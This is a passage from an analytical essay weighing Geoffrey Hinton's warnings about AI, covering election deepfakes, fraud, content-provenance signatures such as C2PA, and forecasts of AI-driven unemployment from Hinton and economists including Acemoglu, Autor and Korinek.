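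Anonymous fakes were also easy to make. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories but could still produce fake election images. Most also failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

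Ahmed also describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI said it had stopped. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. This matters because Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who doubted that fakes would do much harm in 2024, expected people to protect themselves by relying more on outlets they already trusted. That protection fails if a short-staffed local newspaper prints a false story.

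There is not yet a good estimate of how any of this affected the results. Two weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about the technology's reliability and effectiveness. The year gave more support than 2024 did to Hinton's forecast of a growing supply of AI material, but his claim that this material corrupts elections still lacks evidence of an effect on votes.

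### Telling real from fake

Hinton said in October 2024 that it was becoming harder to tell AI-generated videos, voices and images from real ones. In an April 2024 survey of 2,501 Canadians by the Dais, a policy organisation at Toronto Metropolitan University, most said they had spotted deepfakes online, and almost a quarter said they did so every week. Such surveys cannot show whether he was right, because respondents can report only the fakes they notice and may also count genuine recordings that look odd.

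Salvi and colleagues measured the same ability for text by asking people after each debate whether their opponent had been a person or an AI. About three in four of those who had debated GPT-4 answered correctly, but only 52% of those who had debated a person did, and the rest took their opponent for an AI. The participants knew that they might be facing an AI, and this seems to have made them suspicious of human opponents too. This is a small-scale example of the second harm in Hinton's warning, disbelief in what is real.

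People also doubted real footage in January 2026. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, journalists found an earlier video of him with immigration officers, and many commenters insisted that it was AI-generated. That month President Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, and newsrooms hesitated because they could not tell whether it was genuine. Poynter (2026) reports that the *New York Times* found detection software of little help.

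Gillmor and Stanley (2024) explain in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that any detection software able to find the telltale features of a fake can probably also help a forger remove them. Visible mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers, have been disappearing as image generators improve.

### Fraud

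Hinton's argument that cheap fakes will multiply fits fraud better than elections, though elections get more attention. Bartlett told him about paid advertisements on Instagram and Facebook in which a cloned Bartlett urged viewers to join a cryptocurrency scheme. Bartlett had spent weeks asking Meta to remove them, but each time one came down, another went up. Some viewers had lost sums in the hundreds and blamed him. Hinton said he had "a smaller version" of the problem, since strangers publish papers that list him as an author, apparently to collect citations.

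A fraudster profits from each victim, so a scam can succeed even if very few people believe it. If a million people see a fake advertisement and one in 10,000 sends $500, the fraudster collects $50,000. A forged election video with the same success rate would change 100 votes, which is almost never enough to change the result.

Hinton gave a statistic only for cyber-attacks. He told Bartlett that they had increased about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024, probably because chatbots make it easier to write phishing messages, which trick people into giving away their passwords. He did not say where the figure came from. It counts attacks rather than money and leaves out cloned voices and faces, so it doesn't show how much people have lost to deepfakes. Bartlett's case helps explain how the fraud works but is weaker evidence of how common it is.

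### From labelling fakes to proving what is real

Speaking in Toronto in October 2024 at the first Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI risk, Hinton said he had changed his mind about how to deal with fakes. He had once hoped that AI-made content could be labelled, according to a Canadian Press report carried by the radio station CKOM, but he now thought it more plausible to prove that real things were real. A political advertisement could contain something like a QR code linking to a website with an identical video. Then, he said, "all you have to do is know that that website is real."

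An AI label works only if the maker of a fake applies it or uses a program that does so automatically. Forgers can strip the label out, edit the picture by hand or run their own image generator. Labels may even help them, because once most AI images carry one, people may mistake an unlabelled fake for a photograph. Proof of origin is information, attached to a recording or linked from it, that lets a viewer check who made it. It requires cooperation only from honest people, who usually have a reason to identify their work.

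Hinton's version is simple and would suit the official advertisements he had in mind, but it would be much less useful against the fakes that caused trouble in recent elections. The forged Slovak recording was presented as a secret conversation, which voters would not expect to find on a politician's website. The fake Biden message reached voters by phone call, which cannot carry a QR code. The scheme could also help a politician lie about a genuine recording, by claiming that it must be fake because the campaign never published it.

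### How signed provenance works

Engineers had been working for some years on a more general form of proof of origin. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. "Provenance" means where something came from and what has happened to it since. Users see this information as Content Credentials, a record they can open to read an image's history.

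The method uses two pieces of cryptography. The first is a hash, a short code, often 64 characters long, that a program calculates from a file. Anyone who runs the same calculation on the same file gets the same code. Brightening one face in a photograph produces a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct the photograph from its code.

The second is a digital signature. A camera maker creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It hides the signing key, *s*, inside the camera's chips and publishes the verification key, *v*. When someone takes a photograph *m*, the camera calculates the hash $h(m)$ and uses *s* to produce a signature

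$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_s(h(m)).$$

Anyone who later receives the photograph can recalculate its hash and use *v* to check whether σ matches. If it does, someone with the signing key signed exactly this file, and nobody has altered it since.

People usually edit photographs, so the standard also records changes. Suppose a witness films a police officer using force and then cuts out a few seconds that would identify the witness. The editing program adds the cut to the file's history and signs the new version with its own key. A viewer can then see that the video came from a certain kind of camera and that someone removed a section. The history may also show that an AI program made the image, so the same system can label AI content if the maker is willing.

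Smith (2025), in *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’*, reports the most optimistic case for C2PA. Bores, a New York state legislator, compares it with HTTPS, which lets a web browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. In the 1990s, many people doubted that anyone would trust the internet with money. Today people are wary of a banking site without a secure connection, and Bores thinks they could learn to be as wary of a picture without credentials.

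### Where it fails

A signature can confirm where a picture came from but not whether it is accurate, just as HTTPS confirms a website's address but not its owner's honesty. In January 2026 the White House published a photograph of a protester arrested in Minneapolis, which someone had altered to add tears and darken her skin. Millions of people saw it. The picture would have passed Hinton's test because it came from the White House. A full C2PA record might have shown the alteration, but only if whoever made it had used software that recorded the change and left the record in place.

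A forger can also obtain a valid signature for a false scene. Gillmor and Stanley describe the simplest way, which is to play a fake video on a good screen and film it with a certified camera. The camera signs the footage because it did record it. Makers could have cameras record depth and movement as well, which a flat screen would not match, but that would make the trick harder, not impossible. Forgers might also extract a signing key from a camera, feed it a false location or get an editing program to sign something it shouldn't.

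Gillmor and Stanley are more worried about what would happen if the system worked. They expect large companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple to decide whose signatures count. Everyone would then treat pictures as suspect if they came from a witness with an old phone or a student who wrote an editing program at home. If trusted editing happened only on a company's servers, the police might obtain a video of their own misconduct before the witness published it. These are strong objections to treating every unsigned image as false, but weaker ones to using signatures as one piece of evidence among several, which is how courts and newspapers already treat photographs.

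They also argue that fakes are mainly a human problem and that people judge a picture by who posted it, what that person stands to gain and whether anyone disputes it. They suggest that voters will stop falling for a new trick once they have seen it. This fits the evidence from 2024 quite well but fraud less well, because each fraud victim may be meeting the trick for the first time.

Proof of origin does not address the danger Hinton described in June 2025. A chatbot that argues for a candidate can identify itself, carry a valid signature and still be wrong in a third of its claims. Hinton also suggested regulation to stop companies from profiting by showing people ever more extreme material in their feeds, but that would not cover such a chatbot either. Since listeners cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend on the people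 who build and deploy the chatbots.

### How far it has spread

By early 2026 companies had built tools for recording the origin of images and video, but ordinary people rarely came across them. Sony and Leica offered Content Credentials on a limited number of cameras, Photoshop users could switch them on, and a free app called ProofMode let journalists sign what they filmed. Some mainstream phones also attached origin data, but Poynter found that few devices or social media platforms had fully adopted any such standard. Email programs, messaging apps and news feeds might have no way to display an image's credentials, and platforms often removed the data when someone uploaded a file.

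HTTPS spread partly because browsers did the checking, so users had to learn only one warning sign. A photograph passes through many more companies than a connection to a bank does, and any of them can remove the record of its history. Bores said that C2PA had to become the default before a missing credential could mean anything. If 5% of genuine photographs carry credentials, a viewer can infer almost nothing from a missing one, but at 95% it would be a reason for suspicion.

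The midterms took place long before that point. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, most chatbots could not recognise fakes they had produced themselves, which suggests that even AI companies were not using such records reliably. A company could solve that problem without help from camera makers or rival platforms by keeping hashes of what its own system generates. An exact hash would miss cropped or compressed copies but catch unaltered ones.

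## 2024 to 2026: Hinton's case that AI will cause mass unemployment

In 2023 Hinton warned of a whole class of unemployed people but did not explain why they would not find new jobs. He gave his reasons over the next two years, mostly in interviews with broadcasters, newspapers and a podcaster.

Publication dates are a poor guide to when Hinton made his remarks, because news sites republish old stories. Ma's article on the *Financial Times* interview ran on 6 September 2025 and again on 12 January 2026. A copy of it, Fortune (2023), is dated more than two years before the interview. *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2025) covered a talk from November 2025, and the magazine reissued the story in August 2026 as *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right* (Fore, 2026). A day later, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan presented the nine-month-old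 remarks as new warnings in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns* (2026).

### The statements in order

In May 2024 Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that he was "very worried about AI taking lots of mundane jobs". When people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, consulted him, he advised them that a universal basic income, a fixed cash payment to every citizen, was a good idea. Islam reported the interview in *‘Godfather of AI’ says universal basic income is a good idea*. Hinton did not say how many jobs would be lost or when.

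In April 2025 Hinton told *CBS Saturday Morning* that he was worried about job losses and a wider wealth gap. Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, describes this as a change of stance. But Hinton had already raised unemployment on *60 Minutes* in 2023 and again with the BBC, so any change of mind came well before this interview. CBS News' own summary, *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, covers the risk of AI takeover but doesn't mention jobs.

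That June, the podcaster Steven Bartlett asked Hinton whether huge job displacement was more probable than not, and Hinton answered that it "definitely" was. He had not offered even a rough probability in 2023. When Bartlett asked for a time frame, Hinton said the displacement was already beginning. He mentioned an article in *The Atlantic* about graduates struggling to find work, though he thought AI might explain only part of that. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he also called joblessness "a fairly urgent short term threat to human happiness".

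Bartlett said the head of a well-known company had told him that its workforce had fallen from just over 7,000 to 3,600 and would reach 3,000 by the end of the summer, because AI agents could handle 80% of customer enquiries. Hinton took this as a sign that displacement had started. The evidence is weak, since Bartlett did not name the company and nobody on the programme knew how many of the workers who left had found other jobs.

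By September Hinton had dropped the qualification and told the *Financial Times* that AI would create massive unemployment. In a Bloomberg television interview on 31 October, he said the big companies were betting on massive job replacement "because that's where the big money is going to be" (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech giants can’t profit from their astronomical investments*). He was more careful again in November, in a discussion with Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown University, where he described other people's opinions by saying that massive unemployment seemed "very likely to a large number of people".

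### The argument in five steps

Hinton has never published the argument as a whole, but it can be pieced together from his interviews. He gave Bartlett the first three steps, gave the fourth in his Bloomberg and Georgetown appearances, and has repeated the fifth since 2023.

1. Machines once replaced human muscle, and workers moved to mental work.
2. AI will replace routine mental work, which he calls "mundane intellectual labor".
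3. Too few new jobs will follow that the displaced workers could do.
4. The companies that pay for AI can recover their spending only by selling it as a replacement for workers.
5. Most of the gains will go to the rich.

Hinton accepts the standard objection, that past technologies created new jobs, in the case of cash machines. He told Bartlett that many bank tellers kept their jobs after the machines were installed and got to do more interesting things. He thinks AI is more like the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which are so much better than people at digging ditches that nobody can now make a living that way. A laborer could move to office work instead. But if AI can do all the routine office work too, he argues, a person would have to be "very skilled" to have a job that AI couldn't just do.

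The argument depends mostly on the third step. A new job does not help displaced workers if AI can do it as soon as it exists. But the step works only if they also have no other work to move into, and by Hinton's own account they do, because he expects AI to be poor at physical work for a long time. A paralegal can become a care assistant. She may earn less and dislike the work, but she will not be unemployed. So the first three steps make a stronger case for people losing good office jobs than for lasting mass unemployment. To establish mass unemployment, Hinton would have to show that employers will not need enough extra physical workers, or that people will refuse the work or be unable to do it.

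The fourth step in Hinton's argument is that AI companies have a financial motive to replace workers. Bloomberg expected Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon to raise their combined yearly capital spending from $360 billion to $420 billion, and OpenAI had announced about $1 trillion of infrastructure deals. When the interviewer asked whether such investments could pay off without destroying jobs, Hinton said, "I believe that it can't."

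Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI suppliers need $250 billion a year to recover what they have spent. If employers save $80,000 a year for each worker they replace and pay a quarter of that to the suppliers, they would have to replace 12.5 million workers. But an employer who keeps a worker and uses AI to get an extra $80,000 worth of work that customers will buy can afford the same $20,000. A billion subscribers paying $20 a month would also bring in $240 billion a year. Hinton is right that the most obvious way to sell AI to a firm is to cut its wage bill, but "can't" is too strong.

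The size of the investment also reflects only investors' hopes. Fore cites HSBC estimates that OpenAI would not make a profit until at least 2030 and might need more than $207 billion to support its growth. If the investment fails, the workers whom investors expected AI to replace may keep their jobs.

The fifth step could hold even if unemployment stayed low. Hinton expects the gains to go to the companies that supply or use AI. Whether they do depends on taxes, wages and ownership, and he told Bloomberg that the problem lies in "how we organize society". A government could therefore prevent this outcome without slowing AI down.

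### The complaint letters

Hinton's best example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. Reading a complaint, thinking about it and writing a reply used to take her 25 minutes. Now it takes five minutes to scan the letter into a chatbot, check its draft and occasionally tell it to revise. She can answer five times as many letters, so, Hinton said, the service needs "five times fewer of her".

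That conclusion holds if the number of letters stays the same. In an office where ten people each spend 35 hours a week on complaints, each person would answer 84 letters a week at 25 minutes a letter, and the office would answer 840. At five minutes a letter, each person could answer 420.

| Letters arriving each week | Staff needed before AI | Staff needed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (no change) | 10 | 2 |
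| 1,680 (twice as many) | 20 | 4 |
| 4,200 (five times as many) | 50 | 10 |

If the number of letters doubled, six of the ten jobs would still disappear. Saving all ten would take a fivefold rise. Faster replies don't in themselves give patients more to complain about, but patients have chatbots too, and someone who would never have spent an evening writing a complaint can now produce one in a few minutes. A doubling is therefore plausible, but a fivefold rise seems much less likely.

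The number of people needed depends more on what the job consists of. If one letter in ten is delicate and still takes 25 minutes, the average rises to seven minutes and the office needs 2.8 people instead of two, which is a small difference. But if letters take up only half of the working week, and AI doesn't speed up the meetings and phone calls that fill the rest, the office needs six. Radiologists in one study spent 36% of their time interpreting images, so a fivefold gain in reading speed would leave 71 of every 100 posts even if the number of scans didn't rise. The niece's job is a good example for Hinton because it seems to be nearly all one task.

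The office could also shrink without layoffs. If 15% of employees leave each year and the manager doesn't replace them, a staff of ten falls to two in about ten years. Nobody would start a career there during that time, which is the kind of loss Hinton had in mind when he mentioned graduates.

### Health care and plumbing

Hinton makes an exception for health care, where he expects demand to rise as fast as doctors' efficiency, but he told Bartlett that most jobs are not like that. Ma summarised him as saying that health care is the one industry that will be safe, but Hinton's exception covers only people who treat patients. His niece works for a health service, and he uses her job to show how AI cuts staff.

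Patients can want ever more care because it costs them nothing, but somebody else, usually an insurer or a government, pays for it. If that payer spends the saving on something else or uses it to cut taxes, patients' demand for care no longer protects doctors' jobs.

His other exception is physical work. He told Bartlett that it would be "a long time" before AI matched people at physical manipulation, and that a good bet would be to become a plumber, a job he said was pretty well paid. He said paralegals, by contrast, would not be needed for very long. This is sensible advice for one person, but if many former paralegals followed it, they would compete for the same work and plumbers' pay would fall.

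Hinton does not expect either exception to last. He said some kinds of creativity may hold out "for a while", but that no exceptions would remain under superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at almost everything. He guessed that superintelligence would arrive in ten to 20 years, but said it might take 50.

### His view of a basic income

Between 2024 and 2025 Hinton moved from recommending a basic income to stressing its limits. In May 2024 he was worried about inequality, for which cash is an obvious remedy. The Namibian's *We'll need universal basic income*, a reprint of the BBC's report, reports that the British government replied that it had no plans to introduce a basic income. Critics objected that it would be extremely expensive and take money from public services without necessarily reducing poverty.

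In June 2025 he still called it "a good start" that would stop people starving, but he added that many people's dignity depends on their job. Large numbers of unemployed people would not be happy even with the payment, he said, because they need to feel useful. In September he dismissed the idea when the *Financial Times* raised it as a proposal of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying it "won't deal with human dignity".

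These positions are compatible, because a payment can replace wages without replacing the other things people get from work, and Hinton never said that governments should not pay it. But the problem he wanted solved changed. A basic income is close to a full answer if the main harm is poverty, but if it is that people feel useless, a government would have to keep them in work or find something else for them to do, and he has not said how.

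His fifth step also makes a basic income hard to pay for. If the gains go to AI suppliers and their customers, a government has to tax those companies to fund it. Many of the biggest suppliers are American, so the British government would find this harder than the US government would. Hinton told Bartlett that the right response depends on the political system and that political systems were "all going in the wrong direction". When Bartlett brought up the International Monetary Fund's call for policies to prevent mass disruption, Hinton asked whether it had said what those policies should be. Bartlett said no, and Hinton replied that this was the problem. His general answer was "highly regulated capitalism", with rules that let companies profit only by doing things that are good for people, but he has not yet turned this into a policy on jobs.

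### What he predicted for 2026

On 28 December 2025, Jake Tapper interviewed Hinton, who had called 2025 a pivotal year for AI, on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). Asked what 2026 would bring, Hinton said that AI would get even better and that we would see it "having the capabilities to replace many, many jobs". He added that it could already replace jobs in call centres and would be able to replace many others. Ma (2025) quotes him at length.

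This is a forecast about what AI will be able to do. It gives a date but no number of jobs, and it leaves open whether employers will use the capability. Other writers turned it into a forecast about employment. Baab (2025) used the word "wipeout" in the headline *The 'godfather of AI' says the AI jobs wipeout is just beginning*. Alleyne (2025), in *A Stark Warning*, wrote that Hinton had predicted that millions of jobs could disappear by 2026. Taken literally, that deadline was only hours away when the article came out on 31 December 2025. GZERO Media (2025) had used the figure of "millions" three weeks earlier to introduce a different interview with Hinton.

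If employment held up through 2026, that would count against the headlines but not against what Hinton said on CNN, which people can test only by looking at what the year's models can do. Hinton is partly to blame for the confusion, because he had spent the autumn saying that AI would cause massive unemployment, and a journalist could easily hear "capabilities to replace" as the same prediction.

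He supported the prediction with a trend. Every seven months or so, he said, AI becomes able to complete tasks that are twice as long. The rate matches one that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published in March 2025. METR gives models software tasks and defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's score is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model can handle tasks of length $L_0$ today, the trend gives

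$$L(t) = L_0 \times 2^{t/7}$$

after *t* months. A model that starts at one hour reaches a little over three hours after a year. To reach a working month of about 160 hours, it needs just over seven doublings, which take about four years and three months. The best models had passed one hour before Hinton spoke, so on this trend the month would come sooner. That is roughly what he told Tapper, who heard that in a few years AI would do software projects that now take a month of labour, and that "very few people" would then be needed for them.

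Ma illustrates the trend with AI doing in minutes what used to take an hour, but that example shows speed rather than the length of task AI can handle. If a letter takes a person 25 minutes to write, a chatbot that writes it in ten seconds has handled a task of the same length as a chatbot that takes ten minutes. Length matters because a longer task has more steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones.

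The trend matters more for some jobs than others. A complaint letter takes a person 25 minutes and many calls to a call centre are shorter, so AI can attempt both without any more doublings. It is still unclear how reliable its answers are, whether customers will accept them and how much of the work in these jobs is of this kind. Longer tasks should make the biggest difference in software projects. But a 50% success rate is a low standard for replacing an engineer, because somebody has to find out which month-long projects failed.

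Hinton also did not address demand for software. He treated software like complaint letters, where cheaper work means fewer workers, and did not explain why it is not like health care, where people would use more if it cost less. Companies want many programs they cannot afford, so cheaper software could save at least some engineers' jobs.

### Driving in fog

Hinton qualified these predictions at Georgetown, telling Sanders that predicting the future of AI is like driving in fog, where you can see clearly for 100 yards and nothing at 200. He thought the next year or two were fairly clear, but said that "10 years out, we have no idea what's going to happen."

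Hinton's own trend shows why forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every five to nine months, the fastest rate gives tasks about twice as long as the slowest after one year, a tolerable difference for a forecast. After ten years, it gives tasks about 1,600 times as long.

Hinton's fog image fits his CNN prediction, which looked one year ahead, but it fits the rest of his case less well. At Georgetown he also endorsed Bill Gates's prediction that people may soon not be needed for most things, and Elon Musk's that most people may not have to work at all in less than 20 years. If he can see nothing ten years ahead, he cannot know what is likely in 20. His 2016 forecast about radiologists also extended well into the period he describes as fog.

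His forecasts about particular jobs in the near future may therefore deserve the most weight. The job he has brought up most often is call-centre work. In June 2025 he told Bartlett that he would be "terrified" if he worked in a call centre, and a year later he claimed that AI will replace all call-centre workers. That is his most specific job forecast since the one about radiologists, and a safer one, because rising demand is unlikely to save those jobs. He gave no date for it, although it is the nearest-term change he has described.

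He has also become more pessimistic about AI as a whole. When asked in the Bloomberg interview whether he would go back and stop AI from being developed, he paused, then said he didn't know, because it would do tremendous good in health care and education. By November 2026 he had said that the world might have been better off without it, a remark TechRadar quoted in its headline, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*.

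## 2023 to 2026: what economists and AI company leaders forecast for jobs

Hinton has never said how many people he expects AI to put out of work. Economists and AI company leaders have published numerical forecasts, which range from almost no change in employment to an unemployment rate of 20%. The forecasts differ partly because the forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are counting different things.

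### Exposure estimates

In March 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation worldwide. The estimate measures the amount of work exposed, though many readers took it to mean 300 million lost jobs. If AI can do a quarter of the work of each of four people, that counts as one full-time job, but all four may stay employed. Briggs and Kodnani expected AI to help most exposed workers rather than replace them.

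In August 2025, Goldman's economists published a separate estimate that wide adoption of AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers, or 3% to 14% under other assumptions, and would raise unemployment by about half a percentage point during the transition.

Those two numbers can both be right if the job losses come slowly. Suppose 10 million people lose their jobs evenly over ten years and each takes ten months to find another. About 830,000 of them would be out of work at any moment, or roughly 0.5% of the American labour force. If the same 10 million lost their jobs within two years, more than four million would be out of work at once, or about 2.5%. So Goldman agrees with Hinton that AI will take over a good deal of routine mental work, but not that too few new jobs will follow.

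In January 2024 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in rich countries. It thought AI would probably make workers more productive in roughly half of the exposed jobs in rich countries. In the rest, AI might take over the main tasks, which could lower wages and hiring. The IMF did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, or when. It expected AI to widen inequality in most of the cases it considered, and this view of who benefits was its closest match with Hinton's.

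### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, made the best-known mild forecast. In 2024 he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. Under this theorem, if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by about the percentage saving on those tasks times their share of GDP.

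His calculation has four inputs.

1. AI could do or greatly speed up 19.9% of the economy's tasks. This comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania.
2. Firms could profitably automate 23% of those tasks, which leaves 4.6%.
3. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task. Acemoglu averaged early experiments with call-centre workers and with people doing writing tasks.
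4. Labour makes up about 57% of what the tasks cost.

Multiplying them gives

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007,$$

a gain of 0.7% over a whole decade. Acemoglu then lowered this to about 0.55%, because the experiments had used easy tasks with a clear right answer and he expected smaller savings on hard ones. He stood by that figure in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, and put the effect on GDP at 1% to 1.5%.

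Critics have disputed several of the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reruns the calculation with results from newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It replaces the 27% with a projected productivity gain of 175.1%, drops the 23% filter and arrives at a gain of about 20%. But the calculation calls for a cost saving, and a worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 36% of the former time, which is a saving of 64%. Using 64% and restoring Acemoglu's filter gives a gain of 1.7%. Even if AI did the work for free, the gain would be only 2.6%, because the tasks make up so little of the economy.

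The share of tasks is therefore the most important input, and also the one that AI progress has put most in doubt. The 19.9% reflects what researchers thought language models could do in 2023. The 23% comes from an MIT study of when a firm would profit from building an image-recognition system for a particular task. A firm that subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have to build anything. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, also objects that the calculation leaves out other ways AI could raise output.

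*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same multiplication to work out three scenarios for the United States in 2030. Its results show how much the answer depends on that share. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published the paper. The table compares its inputs with Acemoglu's.

| | Share of tasks done with AI | Gain on each task | Labour's share | Product |
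|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 0.27 | 57% | 0.7% |
| Modest scenario, 2030 | 4% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% |
| Substantial scenario, 2030 | 12% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.2% |
| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 30% | 0.80 | 60% | 14.4% |

Korinek and colleagues express the gain on each task as a logarithm, so 0.80 means productivity on the task more than doubles. Multiplying the gain on each task by the share of tasks comes close to the productivity gains in their full model, which are 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. From the modest to the extreme scenario, the share of tasks rises more than sevenfold and the gain on each task less than threefold.

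Acemoglu's estimate of the saving per task has held up better. Korinek and colleagues reviewed trials inside firms and started their scenarios from time savings of 26% to 36% per task. They estimate that people used AI for only about 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. Acemoglu's figure of 4.6% of tasks for the middle of the next decade is still possible, but only if adoption stays slow while the technology improves quickly. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses newer inputs in his framework and forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035.

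Acemoglu's defence is that jobs consist of many different tasks. The Korean news site Digital Today reports that he doubts AI can switch between tasks as people do, and that he gives the example of an X-ray technician, who handles about 30, from organising patient histories to storing images. He told Fortune that really large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can, and he doesn't think it is near. He and Hinton disagree about AI more than about economics. Hinton sees an even chance of AI smarter than people within five to 20 years, and if it arrives, Acemoglu's numbers would stop applying somewhere along the way.

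Acemoglu's forecast is also less comforting for workers than it sounds. He and the economist Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace people without making anything much cheaper. Customers save little, so they have little extra to spend on things that would create new work for the people displaced. Korinek and colleagues found a version of this in a scenario that combined their middle assumptions about AI's abilities, their harshest assumptions about replacement, and slow capital growth. GDP rose by 7.2%, but workers' total income fell. Acemoglu largely accepts Hinton's premise that the gains will go to a few, and wants the public debate to focus on corporate power and inequality.

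### Autor on new work and expertise

David Autor, also at MIT, has the most evidence against Hinton's premise about new jobs. He and three colleagues compared American census records and found that about 60% of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. Over those decades, machines took over many tasks and people moved into newly created ones.

However, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but appeared at about half that rate from 1987 to 2017. Korinek and colleagues use the lower rate in their modest scenario. The earlier rate is therefore no longer the natural starting point, even for an optimistic forecast.

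In a 2025 paper with Neil Thompson, Autor looked at how automation changes a job depending on which part a machine takes over, but he doesn't forecast a number of jobs. If the machine takes the simple part, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. If it takes the difficult part, more people can do the job and pay falls. Accounting clerks lost their routine bookkeeping to computers and became better paid, while inventory clerks lost the skilled part of their work to computers and became more numerous and worse paid.

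For Hinton's niece, who answers complaint letters, the question is whether drafting replies was the skilled part of her job. If it was, her employer may later fill her post with someone paid less, a loss that would not appear in exposure or unemployment figures.

Autor hopes that AI will instead spread good jobs more widely. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), he argued that it could help people with some training, such as nurses, make decisions that only doctors, lawyers or other highly paid experts make now. This depends on trained people still being needed to act on AI's advice. If AI can make a decision alone, neither the doctor nor the nurse would be needed for it.

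### Korinek's scenarios

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek and his coauthor Suh model what happens to wages if AI improves until it can do every task. They rank tasks by how much computation they need, including physical tasks such as folding laundry, which is computationally difficult. As computing improves, machines take over the tasks that need the least computation first, then progressively harder ones.

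Automation lowers wages by taking tasks away from people, while investment raises them because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise for a long time while both are happening. They may rise forever if there are always harder tasks that only people can do. But if machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, because nobody will pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same work.

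Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that wages can fall well before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than investment can respond, but that some tasks could stay human because people choose not to automate them. Korinek thus treats Hinton's premise that too few new jobs will follow as something that may or may not hold.

The model behind the three scenarios for 2030 divides workers into those in cognitive occupations and everyone else, such as builders and drivers. Cognitive occupations cover management, professional, sales and office jobs, and employ 62% of American workers. In the model, AI directly affects only this group.

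| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI's work that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
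| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the model, unemployment rises because cognitive workers leave their old occupations faster than other occupations can take them on. A software engineer, for example, can't become an electrician in a month. Electricians do well in the meantime, since a richer economy needs more physical work. This supports Hinton's advice to become a plumber, at least until 2030, because the model leaves out any rapid progress in robotics.

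In the extreme scenario, unemployment depends heavily on how quickly employers can cut wages. If they could do so at once, unemployment would be only 3.1%, but wages for cognitive work would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages hardly moved, unemployment would reach 15.2%. Hinton's forecast of massive unemployment could therefore prove wrong even if office workers do very badly.

The extreme scenario also supports his premise that the gains will go to the rich. GDP is 32.4% higher, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%. Since $0.452 \times 1.324$ is almost exactly 0.60, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive the extra income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI, and note that no government has made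 transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

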